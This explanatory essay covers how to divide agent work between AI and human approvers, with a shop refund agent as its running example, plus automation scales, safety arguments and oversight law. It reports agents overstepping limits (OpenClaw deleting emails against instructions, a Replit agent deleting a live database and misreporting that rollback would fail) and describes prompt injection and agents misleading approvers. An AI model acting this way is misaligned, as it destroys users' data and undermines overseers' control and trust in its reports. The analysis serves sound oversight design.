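# Human approval and completion of AI agents' actions: how to divide the work, whether it makes agents safer, and how staff and customers respond

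## Ways to divide a task between an agent and a person

People can stay involved in work that an AI agent mostly does by approving its actions or completing the task. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to act, such as by running code, sending messages, changing records or paying bills, whereas a plain chatbot only writes text. Under approval, the agent stops before an action and a person says yes or no. Under completion, the agent prepares everything and a person carries out the last step. In other arrangements, the agent only gives advice. In looser ones, a person watches the agent work or checks its work later.

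Researchers and companies do not agree on what counts as an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with Anthropic's, which stresses that the model directs its own process and tool use. Neither definition specifies how much of a task a person still does. For someone setting up a workflow, a system's tools matter more than whether it is called an agent, because a system without a payment tool cannot pay anyone, however capable its model is.

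### What happens when an agent uses a tool

An action is one use of a tool by an agent, such as sending one email or issuing one refund. *How tool use works*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, describes how the company's Claude models use tools. The developer gives the model a list of tools and the inputs each one takes. To use a tool, the model outputs a structured request with the tool's name and input values. The model cannot run anything itself, so other software reads the request, runs the operation and passes the result back to the model, which may then output another request. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or stops for some other reason.

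An online shop might use an agent to handle refunds. A customer writes that a lamp arrived with a cracked shade. The agent reads the complaint, looks up the order and finds that the customer paid $80 last week. It sets the refund at $80, writes a reply, and outputs a request to the payment tool with the order number and the amount. This request is a line of structured text, which the shop's software can run, discard or hold. Money moves only when the software passes the request to the payment service and the service carries it out.

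An approval gate fits into that gap by stopping the agent until a person approves or rejects a stated action. The gate has to be built into the shop's software. If the shop only writes "ask before you pay" into the agent's instructions, the agent may well ask nearly every time, but nothing blocks the payment when it doesn't.

Anthropic runs a few tools on its own servers, including web search and code execution. These have usually finished by the time the developer's software receives the response, so the shop usually cannot hold each use for approval. It can still switch each tool on or off.

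The request on hold may be wrong for different reasons. The agent may have misread the price. It may have added a $20 voucher that nobody asked for, which is overreach, an action beyond the task the agent was given. Or the complaint may contain an instruction to refund $800, written in white on a white background. This is prompt injection, which means hiding text in a page, file or message to make an agent follow someone else's instructions.

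### Five arrangements for one refund

In the most cautious arrangement, the agent advises and the person acts. The agent reads the complaint and the order, then tells an employee that a full refund looks right because the photo shows the damage and the order is recent. The employee decides the amount, writes to the customer and makes the payment in the shop's usual system. The agent only needs permission to read orders.

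The agent can also prepare the refund and leave a person to complete it. It saves a reply in the drafts folder and enters $80 in the refund form. The employee can change either one before sending the reply and submitting the form under their own login. The agent has tools for writing drafts and filling in forms, but not for paying.

When the agent acts after approval, it has access to the payment tool. It requests the refund, the software holds the request, and the employee sees the order number, the amount and two buttons. If the employee approves, the software pays immediately. To the employee this may feel the same as completing the refund, since both can take one click, but the two arrangements differ in who is able to pay. If a shop forgets to require approval for the payment tool, the agent pays without asking, whereas an agent that only fills in forms still cannot pay. Approval also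 covers only what the screen states, so an employee who sees "$80, order 4417" has not approved the wording of the reply.

In the fourth arrangement, the agent acts while a person watches and can stop it. The agent issues refunds as it works through the complaints, and the employee follows them on a live list with a stop button. The shop may delay each payment by ten minutes to give the employee time to cancel it, but the payments still go out if the employee is at lunch. If the employee stops the agent partway through a job, somebody has to take over the rest.

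Finally, the agent can act first and a person can review its actions afterwards. For example, the agent pays refunds all day, and the employee reads the log the next morning or a sample of it every Friday. The employee can then correct the agent's instructions and write to customers, but any wrong refunds have already been paid. This matters most for irreversible actions, meaning those that cannot be undone or would cost about as much to undo as the harm itself. A mistaken $80 refund is probably irreversible in this sense, since chasing the customer for the money could easily cost the shop $80 in staff time.

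The clearest distinction among the five is between approval and watching, which differ in what happens when the person does nothing. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes this difference using terms from the researchers Baum and Laux. A person "in the loop" is part of the process, which produces no output without them, while a person "on the loop" is outside the process and can prevent, change or override its output. The study's own setting is an example of later review, because tutors read records of students' chats with an AI system and gave feedback on its answers after the students had received them.

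### Where the scales of automation come from

Engineers were ranking such arrangements long before language models. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, introduced a ten-level scale. At level 1 the computer gives no help. It offers a full set of options at level 2, a short list at level 3, and one recommendation at level 4. At level 5 it carries out the recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. From level 7 up, the computer acts without asking for approval. It must report afterwards at level 7, reports only on request at level 8, and reports only if its program determines that it should at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the person.

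Versions of the scale differ, so a level number can confuse readers unless the version is given. *Automation as alien* (Sheridan, 2014) lists nine levels, and the old level 10 has become level 9. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) describes the lowest levels of the 1978 scale as a person doing the whole job until the computer takes over to carry out the decision. At the bottom of the later version that it reprints, the person makes all the decisions and takes all the actions. The 1978 wording suits undersea work, where a mechanical arm has to do the work whoever decides, but it leaves no place for an agent that prepares a refund and a person who pays it.

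In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) largely fixed this with a revised framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate and how far. They split the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For the refund agent, these are roughly reading the complaint and fetching the order, judging whether the damage qualifies, setting the amount, and paying. The shop can set a separate level of automation for each. If a person completes the refund, the first three functions are highly automated and payment is not automated at all. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes human work rather than merely replacing it. The shop's employee who used to investigate complaints now mostly checks the agent's conclusions.

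Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objected to the single ladder, calling it "mind-limiting". On a ladder, every gain in automation looks like a loss of human control. Shneiderman put the two on separate axes and argued that designers should seek a high degree of both. The refund agent with an approval gate shows why this is plausible. It does nearly all the work, and the employee can still refuse any payment, yet it ranks only at level 5, halfway up the ladder.

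### A scale for AI agents

The most relevant recent scale, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), ranks agents by the role that remains for the user. The paper defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and treats it as a choice separate from capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and one that can only use a calculator may run all day unsupervised.

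To show this, they keep the model, tools and request the same and vary only the role. The request is for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

- As an operator, the user plans the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report on demand.
- As a collaborator, the user edits the agent's plan, keeps some of the steps (the analysis of datasets, say) and can take over the agent's work at any time.
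- As a consultant, the user comments and requests changes, but may have no way to take over directly.
- As an approver, the user hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants a consequential action signed off.
- As an observer, the user can read the activity log and has one control, an emergency off-switch.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, a 2026 framework for sorting a company's own agents by risk, adopts these five levels and requires stricter governance at the higher ones. The names don't mean the same thing in every scale. Lassiter and Bent compare this scale with an earlier one by Morris and colleagues, in which the "consultant" is the AI.

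At the approver level, the agent contacts the user for little besides approval, and it doesn't seek approval for every action. Agents at lower levels also seek approval, but they contact the user for other reasons too. The difference in risk between the approver and observer levels can be small. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that needs only one simple approval to earn revenue has similar risks to one that can earn revenue alone.

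Feng and colleagues use "user" to mean whoever makes the initial request. In the shop, that could be the customer with the cracked lamp, while the person at the approval gate is an employee. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, divide the roles in a way that fits the shop better. The shop is the delegator, which sets the objective and grants the authority to act. The employee is an operator who approves or intervenes on the shop's behalf, and the customer is an affected person who may have no control over the agent.

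With those cautions, the five arrangements line up with the two scales approximately as follows.

| Arrangement | If the person does nothing | Nearest of the ten levels | Nearest user role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent advises, person acts | No refund | 2 to 4 | Operator |
| Agent prepares, person completes | No refund, the draft waits | 4 for the decision, none for the last step | Collaborator, loosely |
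| Agent acts after approval | No refund, the request waits | 5 | Approver, if the agent asks about little else |
| Agent acts, person can stop it | The refund goes out | 6, or 7 with live reports | Observer, if the only control is an off-switch |
| Agent acts, person reviews later | The refund goes out | 7 or 8 | Observer |

Someone judging a finished product may want to test its level of autonomy rather than rely on the supplier's claim. Feng and colleagues propose running the agent alone on a set of tasks, then adding more help from a user in each round until it reaches a chosen score. The least help it needs to reach that score determines its level. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes a cheaper method that scores the code around the model for the impact the agent can have and the oversight it is under, without running the agent on any task. Feng and colleagues accept code inspection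 as a first look, but it cannot capture how the agent and user interact in practice.

### Why one workflow mixes several arrangements

A single label doesn't suit a whole workflow well, because some actions can do much more damage than others. The shop might let the agent read orders freely, since looking one up harms nobody. The agent might also pay refunds under $30 with a weekly review, hold refunds from $30 to $500 for approval, and only fill in the form for larger ones. If a customer reports an injury, the agent might only advise. Each of these is a standing rule, a decision made in advance to allow a kind of action, forbid it, or ask each time.

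*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this kind of layering based on what is at stake, with a person approving each decision that exceeds a set value or involves vulnerable people. It recommends layering because every arrangement has a weakness. Approving each decision gives the strongest control, but it slows the work and turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high. Watching depends on vigilance, which fades. Reviewing overall results works at any volume but finds harm to individuals late.

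Developers can set rules about amounts and categories in advance, but some reasons to involve a person only emerge while the agent is working. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) therefore combines reviews that the developer specifies beforehand with reviews that the software triggers during a run, for instance when costs build up or the agent's behaviour looks unusual. In the shop, forty refunds of $29 in an hour would pass every rule about amounts but should still bring in an employee. The shop could also add a checkpoint after every fifty complaints, a planned pause when a person checks all the work done since the last one.

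### What "human in the loop" leaves open

Suppliers and regulators often call these arrangements "human in the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase to several traditions that have since merged. The person's role was to prevent unintended harm in aviation, to authorise consequential actions in autonomous weapons, and to supply feedback for training in machine learning. The paper's own broad definition includes anyone who gives feedback, validates output, makes decisions or labels data.

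Other authors define "in the loop" differently. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reserves the phrase for a person who approves each decision. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) uses it for a person who can review and steer the agent throughout its work. The employee who watches the live list of refunds is therefore in the loop under the second definition but not the first. Under the broadest definition, even an employee who labelled old complaints to train the agent and has never seen a live refund could count.

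Pilots and air traffic controllers argued for years over whether to stay in the loop. Sheridan answered that the real debate is about the level of automation, which is not a binary choice. Zhu and Cai add that what a person can see depends on their position in the process. An employee who approves the plan "refund today's damaged items" cannot notice that the agent later enters $800 instead of $80. An employee who sees every action may overlook the one that matters among hundreds. If the agent pays the refund before asking, Zhu and Cai call this notification rather than control.

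A shop that buys a refund agent "with a human in the loop" therefore still has to find out which actions need a person's approval, what that person sees, and whether the refund goes through if nobody responds.

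## The safety reasons for keeping a person in final control

An approval gate takes an employee's time and makes the customer wait, so a shop needs a reason to keep one. People who want a person to have the final say over an agent's actions usually give one of four reasons. Agents still make errors that nobody can undo. An attacker may hijack the agent by prompt injection, or training may have given it aims its makers did not intend. Only the person knows what they wanted and has the authority to decide. And when something goes wrong, somebody must answer for it. These reasons don't all justify the same arrangement, and some support limiting what an agent can do at least as well as they support asking an employee for approval.

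### Errors that nobody can undo

The argument from error rests on three premises:

1. Agents make mistakes often enough to matter.
2. Some of their actions are irreversible, so a correction afterwards comes too late.
3. A person who sees such an action beforehand will stop enough of the bad ones to justify the delay.

If all three hold, a person should approve irreversible actions or carry them out. The argument gives no reason to approve an order lookup.

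Current agents still fail at many whole jobs. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real paid freelance projects and measures how often evaluators judge the result at least as good as a human professional's. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But the index measures the quality of finished work. A dull product video counts as a failure even though it harms nobody, so the score doesn't show how often a shop's agent would pay the wrong person.

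The trend also counts against the argument. When researchers introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. If agents keep improving like this, they may soon make fewer mistakes on routine work than the employees who check them. Those employees may then block good actions as well as bad ones.

Human approval can still be worthwhile when an agent makes fewer errors, because the size of the loss matters too. If p is the chance that an action is wrong, c the chance that a reviewer catches a wrong action, and L the loss if it goes through, one review saves p × c × L on average. Suppose that one payment in 1,000 is wrong, the reviewer catches half of the wrong ones, and each review costs 20 cents of an employee's time. Reviewing an $80 refund then saves 4 cents, which is less than the review costs, while reviewing a $5,000 payment saves $2.50. The break-even point is $400. If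 the agent becomes ten times more reliable, the break-even point rises to $4,000, but larger payments are still worth reviewing. Companies also tend to give more reliable agents bigger jobs, so L rises as p falls.

These figures are invented. The catch rate is the one a shop is most likely to overestimate, because reviewers in experiments often approve actions they should have stopped.

### Two users who told their agents to ask first

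In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected her main inbox to OpenClaw, an open-source agent. She asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). The agent had worked well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox, but it deleted more than 200 emails from her main one.

The software developer Simon Willison (2026), who reposted Yue's account, describes screenshots in which the agent runs one command after another while she asks what it is doing. One command is labelled "Nuclear option" and targets everything older than 15 February that isn't on a keep list. According to Krebs on Security (2026), Yue ordered the agent to stop but could not halt it from her phone, so she had to run to the Mac mini.

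Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* attributes the failure to "context compaction". A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long session reaches the limit, the agent's software compresses the earlier text. Here the compressed version left out Yue's instruction. The test inbox was smaller, which probably explains why weeks of testing had not exposed the problem.

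Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, had a similar experience in July 2025. He was testing an agent from Replit, a company whose product builds and runs software from plain-language requests. A code freeze was in force, meaning nothing in the live system was supposed to change. Lemkin had also instructed the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (SFist, 2025). The agent deleted the live database anyway. Fortune (2025) reported that it held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

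When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had panicked. It also told him that a rollback, which restores an earlier version of the system, would not work. Lemkin recovered the data by hand, and The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described rollbacks as covering database changes. There is no more reason to trust the agent's claim that it panicked than its claim about the rollback.

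Both users had told their agents to ask, but no software enforced that instruction. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, draws this lesson from the inbox incident. An instruction is part of the text that the model reads, so the model may lose it, misread it or give other text more weight. If OpenClaw's software had held every deletion until Yue approved it, her emails would have stayed where they were even if compaction had erased her instruction.

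A shop can test whether the system it bought enforces human approval by having an employee use a test account to tell the agent to issue a refund without asking anyone. If the refund goes through, the system does not enforce approval.

The incidents are weaker evidence of irreversible harm, because Lemkin got the data back and email services usually let people restore deleted messages for a while. Each story also comes from one user's posts, so the incidents cannot show how often such failures happen. They do show how much a user can come to rely on an instruction that has worked so far.

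Replit's response suggests an alternative to approval. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced an automatic separation between development and live databases, better rollbacks, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. An agent that cannot reach the live database cannot delete it, even if no one reviews its actions, and a reliable rollback lets the company undo an action that would otherwise be irreversible. Where a company can make such changes cheaply, they protect it better than a reviewer who might be tired. These changes don't help with a payment to a stranger or an email to a customer.

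### Hijacked agents and unintended aims

An agent's accidental mistake is usually as likely to look odd as not. It is more worrying if the agent is working well towards the wrong goal. An outsider can cause this with prompt injection. Training can also cause it by giving the model aims that its makers did not intend, which researchers call misalignment. The argument for human control is that testing the model cannot yet rule out either problem, so a company needs a check that works even if the model is pursuing the wrong goal, such as a person who can refuse the action.

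Prompt injection is the more immediate problem for the shop. If an attacker hides an instruction in a complaint to refund $800 for an $80 lamp, the model may follow it, because the shop's instructions and the attacker's both reach the model as text. An employee who sees the lamp's price beside the refund amount can refuse. A consensus report by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists defences against prompt injection among its research priorities, so a shop can't safely assume its supplier has solved the problem.

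The risk from unintended aims is harder to judge. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that it is "very unlikely" that a model has severe misalignment that affects all its behaviour and that the company has missed. If a model does have such misalignment, the company rates catastrophic harm from it as only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". A commentary titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company had also raised its overall rating for this kind of risk from "very low" to "low".

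The evaluation group METR examined that rating in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but didn't.

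Their reason for agreeing matters more here than the agreement itself. If the risk is low because models are not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, it may rise as models improve, even if the models' aims stay the same. That is a reason to build outside checks now, but it doesn't show that a refund agent is likely to be deliberately working against the shop. The review concerns catastrophic harm, which Anthropic considers less likely to come from its customers' use of the models than from its own.

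The Anthropic researcher who posts as evhub (2025) worries about future models but, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, considered most language models of the time "pretty well aligned". If so, requiring human approval to guard against unintended aims would interrupt a lot of legitimate work to catch a rare problem. Such judgments call for caution because, as Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. It is also hard to tell whether good scores on alignment tests reflect good aims or training that taught the models to game the tests.

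Even the cause of a known incident can be disputed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces a complaint by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin about a letter to Congress that Anthropic later walked back. The letter attributed incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders to a "misconfiguration" rather than misaligned goals. METR's June progress report (2026) avoids some of this difficulty by grading incidents on what the agent did. One of its two scales measures how far the agent knowingly exceeded the scope its user intended, for example by breaking out of a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. An approval gate has the same advantage, because an employee can refuse an $800 refund without knowing why the agent asked for it.

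A person is a poor defence, however, if the agent controls what that person sees. A hijacked agent that also writes the summary on the approval screen could describe the $800 as a refund for ten lamps. The shop can keep the employee from depending on the agent's description by taking the amount and recipient straight from the tool request and the price from its own records. A very capable agent with hidden aims might instead spread a harmful plan over many steps that each look harmless, and the shop has no such simple defence against that. These limits are why Bengio and colleagues list human oversight alongside nine other principles for managing agents, including interruptibility and least privilege, which means giving an agent no more access than its task requires.

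### What the person wanted, and the right to decide

Even a perfectly reliable agent that nobody is trying to manipulate could do the wrong thing, because requests leave a lot unsaid. An owner who writes "sort out today's complaints" may want to be generous to a regular customer and strict with one who has returned six lamps this year. If the agent can't find those preferences in the records, it has to guess, and only the owner can say whether it guessed right.

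An agent can know what a person wants without having the authority to do it. Suppose the agent adds a $20 voucher to a refund, and the owner would have been glad to offer one. The agent guessed correctly, but nobody had authorised it to give away $20. Yan makes this distinction in the study of permission rules, where a user's preference does not count as authorisation for an action outside the task. The argument for keeping a person in final control therefore holds even for an agent that predicts people's wishes very well, because the decision to give away the shop's money belongs to the shop.

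The claim about knowledge is the easier one to dispute. An agent that has read five years of complaints may have better information about the owner's habits than the employee who approves its actions, who may be new. The employee knows even less about what the customer wants. People also routinely exercise authority in advance. An owner who sets a standing rule allowing refunds under $30 has already decided on all of those refunds and doesn't need to approve each one.

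Standing rules work if the owner can foresee the cases. Whether an action is acceptable often depends on its context, as Yan notes from earlier research on permissions, so a rule that suits one case may not fit the next. People also seem reluctant to decide in advance. Yan let one group of participants without professional software backgrounds set rules in advance for four kinds of agent action, such as spending money and deleting things. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, leaving the decision until later.

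That choice shows that people want to keep the decision, which supports the argument about authority. It is weaker evidence that they decide well, since the same participants then approved many actions beyond the assigned task. For a shop, it is sensible for someone with authority to set the agent's limits and be able to change them, with approval gates for cases the owner would want to decide each time.

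### Someone has to answer for the result

If an agent wrongly refuses a refund or sends a customer's address to a stranger, the customer is owed an explanation and probably a remedy. An agent can't meaningfully provide either. Replit's agent told Lemkin that the deletion was "a catastrophic failure on my part", but it had no money to pay him and no job to lose, and Masad had to promise changes. So a person or an organisation must answer for what the agent does. Since it is unfair to blame people for things they could not control, whoever answers for the agent's actions should also have control over them. For this reason, many people have an employee approve the agent's actions before they take effect, and some laws require human oversight of certain decisions.

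In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how giving a person the final say can go wrong. She uses "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that folds in a crash to protect the people inside, but here the person protects the reputations of the technology and the company behind it.

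One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room made the valve appear shut, but it showed only that the system had signaled it to close. The operators acted on what they could see, and much of the early blame fell on them. Another case is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in confusing conditions after years of automation doing most of the flying. They made serious errors, but the system's designers had shaped the situation they were in.

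The shop could unintentionally create a moral crumple zone if it has an employee approve one refund every minute on a screen that shows only an order number and an amount. If the employee approves an $800 refund for an $80 lamp, the log records who clicked "approve", so the manager, the supplier and perhaps the customer can blame the employee. But the employee did not choose the agent, the pace or the screen, and could not see the lamp's price.

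Elish's criticism implies that people have to be held responsible for what they control. An employee can fairly be held responsible for an approval if they have the price, the complaint and enough time, and can refuse without getting into trouble for slowing things down. The shop is responsible for the pace of work and the approval screen. Suppliers share the responsibility. Bengio and colleagues describe it as spread across developers, the companies that deploy agents, cloud platforms and open-source projects, and conclude that no single actor can ensure that agents are reliable and secure.

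The argument from accountability is probably the weakest of the four for approval gates. A company can be answerable for an action that none of its staff approved, just as it is for a vending machine that takes a customer's money. To be answerable, it needs a record of what the agent did, someone with the power to put it right, and a willingness to pay. A gate adds to this only if the approver can affect the outcome, since otherwise the approver is only there to take the blame.

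### The dispute over fully autonomous agents

Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and two co-authors took the firmest position in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), arguing that the risks to people grow with the control a user cedes to a system. They rank systems by how much control the system has. At the bottom is a model whose output has no effect on what the program does next, higher up are models that choose among tools, and at the top is a fully autonomous agent that writes and runs new code without constraints set by its developers. They see many foreseeable harms from fully autonomous agents and no clear benefit that would justify those harms, and they prefer systems that keep some human control.

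The paper's historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People checked the warning against other systems and found that it was an error. The example fits the argument from error closely, since few actions are less reversible than a nuclear launch. It is a less useful guide to ordinary agents, most of which could not do anything comparable.

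Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) argues that rules requiring a person to approve every action will add friction without necessarily adding safety. Anthropic would rather focus on whether people can monitor an agent and step in effectively. The company sells agents and benefits if customers find them less annoying, but the argument does not depend on its motives. Yan also warns that requiring approval for each use of a tool can flood people with requests that they then rubber-stamp.

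The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Mitchell and her co-authors oppose agents without limits, while Anthropic opposes requiring approval for every action. A shop that gives its agent a fixed set of tools and asks for approval only when the stakes are high could agree with both. Full autonomy has also become harder to define since 2025, because coding agents now routinely write and run new code, often inside sandboxes and permission rules. Whether such an agent counts as fully autonomous depends on how well those limits hold.

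People still disagree about whether being able to step in is enough. Yue was watching her agent and tried to intervene when she saw the problem, which is roughly a person's role under Anthropic's approach. She failed because the agent deleted emails faster than she could reach the computer. Watching might have been enough if each deletion had been delayed by ten minutes, or if a stop button on her phone had worked. So the answer depends partly on speed. Supervision can replace approval if a person can notice a bad action and stop it before it does harm. But the person has to decide beforehand when an action takes effect at once and cannot be undone, like a bank transfer to a stranger.

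## Choosing which actions need a person

A shop can list its agent's tools and the worst harm each one could cause. The refund agent reads orders, writes to customers, changes delivery addresses, issues refunds and perhaps pays suppliers. The shop first marks any step the law reserves for people. It then sorts the remaining actions by the harm they could cause, and finally checks whether a review would save more than it costs. The law comes first because it applies even when a review isn't worth the money.

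### Steps that the law reserves for people

Laws on human involvement mostly cover decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan or medical treatment. Few are likely to apply to an $80 refund, but several could apply if the same shop used a second agent to rank applicants for warehouse jobs.

The European Union's AI Act treats certain uses of AI as high-risk, including employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. Article 14 requires providers of such systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system. A separate article requires the company that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary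 competence, training and authority.

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each output. A recruiter who monitors the ranking agent, understands its work and can overrule it might satisfy the article without approving each ranking. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can lift this requirement for some police and border work.

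These duties do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the act's third chapter, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and these include Article 14. Companies must already take measures to support AI literacy among staff who work with AI, so the recruiter should get some training now.

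The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), is already in force. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Where it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person have a human look at the case, give their own view and contest the result. (The European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025, so anyone relying on these exceptions should check the current text.)

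A refused refund might count as a legal effect if consumer law entitled the customer to the money, though this is arguable. The shop can largely avoid the question by letting the agent grant refunds and leaving any refusal to an employee.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed a loophole in Article 22. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored how likely people were to repay a loan, and a lender turned down an applicant after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The judgment concerned a score that one company sold to another, but the reasoning probably extends further. If the shop's recruiter rejects everyone the agent ranks below 60 without opening their applications,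 the agent's ranking is arguably the decision.

European data protection authorities said in guidelines they revised in 2018 that oversight must be more than "a token gesture". Under these guidelines, a reviewer such as the recruiter needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

California's test is more specific. The state's privacy regulator has written rules for technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. A business that already uses such technology must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules apply only to businesses that the state's consumer privacy act covers, which leaves out most small shops. Technology falls outside them if a person is involved in the decision in all of these ways:

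- The person knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision.
- The person reviews and analyses the output along with any other relevant information.
- The person has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

If any of these is missing, the business must tell people about the technology beforehand, explain on request how it reached a decision, and usually let them opt out. It can avoid offering the opt-out by, for example, letting people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision.

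Some American states go further with health insurers and let only a clinician refuse care. In California, since January 2025, only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may refuse, delay or change care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. They must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Texas bars automated systems from making an adverse decision "wholly or partly", so even having an agent draft a refusal for a doctor to sign could break the rule. Insurers there may still use automated systems for administrative support and to detect fraud.

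The insurance laws restrict refusals far more than approvals. An insurer could therefore let an agent approve routine scans on its own and send every proposed refusal to a doctor.

A click alone satisfies none of these tests. An employee who sees only "Applicant 212: reject" and a button has nothing to analyse. For the review to count, the company needs to give the reviewer the application, time to read it and permission to disagree. It should also record how often reviewers disagree. If they confirm 2,000 rejections in a row, a regulator could reasonably conclude that the agent is making the decisions.

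### Sorting the remaining actions by harm

For everything else, the shop is free to choose, and reversibility is a good place to start. Operator was an early OpenAI agent that used a web browser on a person's behalf. The *Operator System Card* (2025) describes how the company graded the agent's actions by their potential harm and by how easily someone could reverse a bad outcome. OpenAI also ran the model without safeguards on 100 prompts that resembled ordinary use. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance, and a user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe. In those five, the model sent an email to the wrong person, removed labels from emails in bulk (twice), ordered the wrong food, and set a reminder to take medication on the wrong date.

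Anyone can correct the reminder in seconds, but that only helps if they notice the mistake before the dose is missed. So the shop should ask how soon someone would notice an error, as well as whether the action can be undone. A wrong note on an order may go unnoticed for months, while a customer who receives $8 instead of $80 will complain the same day.

It should also consider what an action could do if it went wrong, rather than its intended effect. In 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 deleted some users' files when they ran it with full access and no sandbox. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, the model was trying to change the setting for a temporary directory and accidentally wiped the user's whole home directory. A list of intended actions would have shown only a routine settings change.

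The next check is whether the action reaches anyone outside the shop. A draft reply affects nobody until someone sends it, but once the customer has read it, the shop can't take it back. Many products use a simple version of this test, separating actions that only read data from actions that change it. Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals* describes an agent that stops before creating, modifying, sending, posting or deleting anything in an external system. Microsoft applied a similar rule in 2025 to plug-ins for its Copilot assistant. Users could normally choose "always allow" for requests that only fetch data, but not for requests that change it.

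This division is easy to enforce, because software can detect which kind of request the agent is making. It isn't completely safe, because reading can also send information out. A web address may contain a customer's email address or an order number, and the site receives it as soon as the agent opens the page. For this reason OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, counts visiting such an address as transmitting private data. It also counts typing private data into a form, even before anyone presses "submit", so asking for approval at the submit button would be too late.

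Payments can be sorted by amount, but some actions cost money without being payments. An agent that accepts a supplier's new terms may commit the shop for a year, and one that changes a delivery address may send a $900 coffee machine to a thief. Small amounts also add up, so the shop needs a limit on the total per day as well as on each refund.

An agent may lack the authority to take an action even if the action costs little, is private and can be reversed. Under OpenAI's guide, only direct instructions from the user count as permission. Text in a web page, email or file does not count, however urgent it looks, so a customer's complaint would not give the refund agent permission to act. Actions that give the agent more power, such as changing sharing settings, creating access keys and granting authorisations, need particular care because a mistake there weakens every other limit on the agent.

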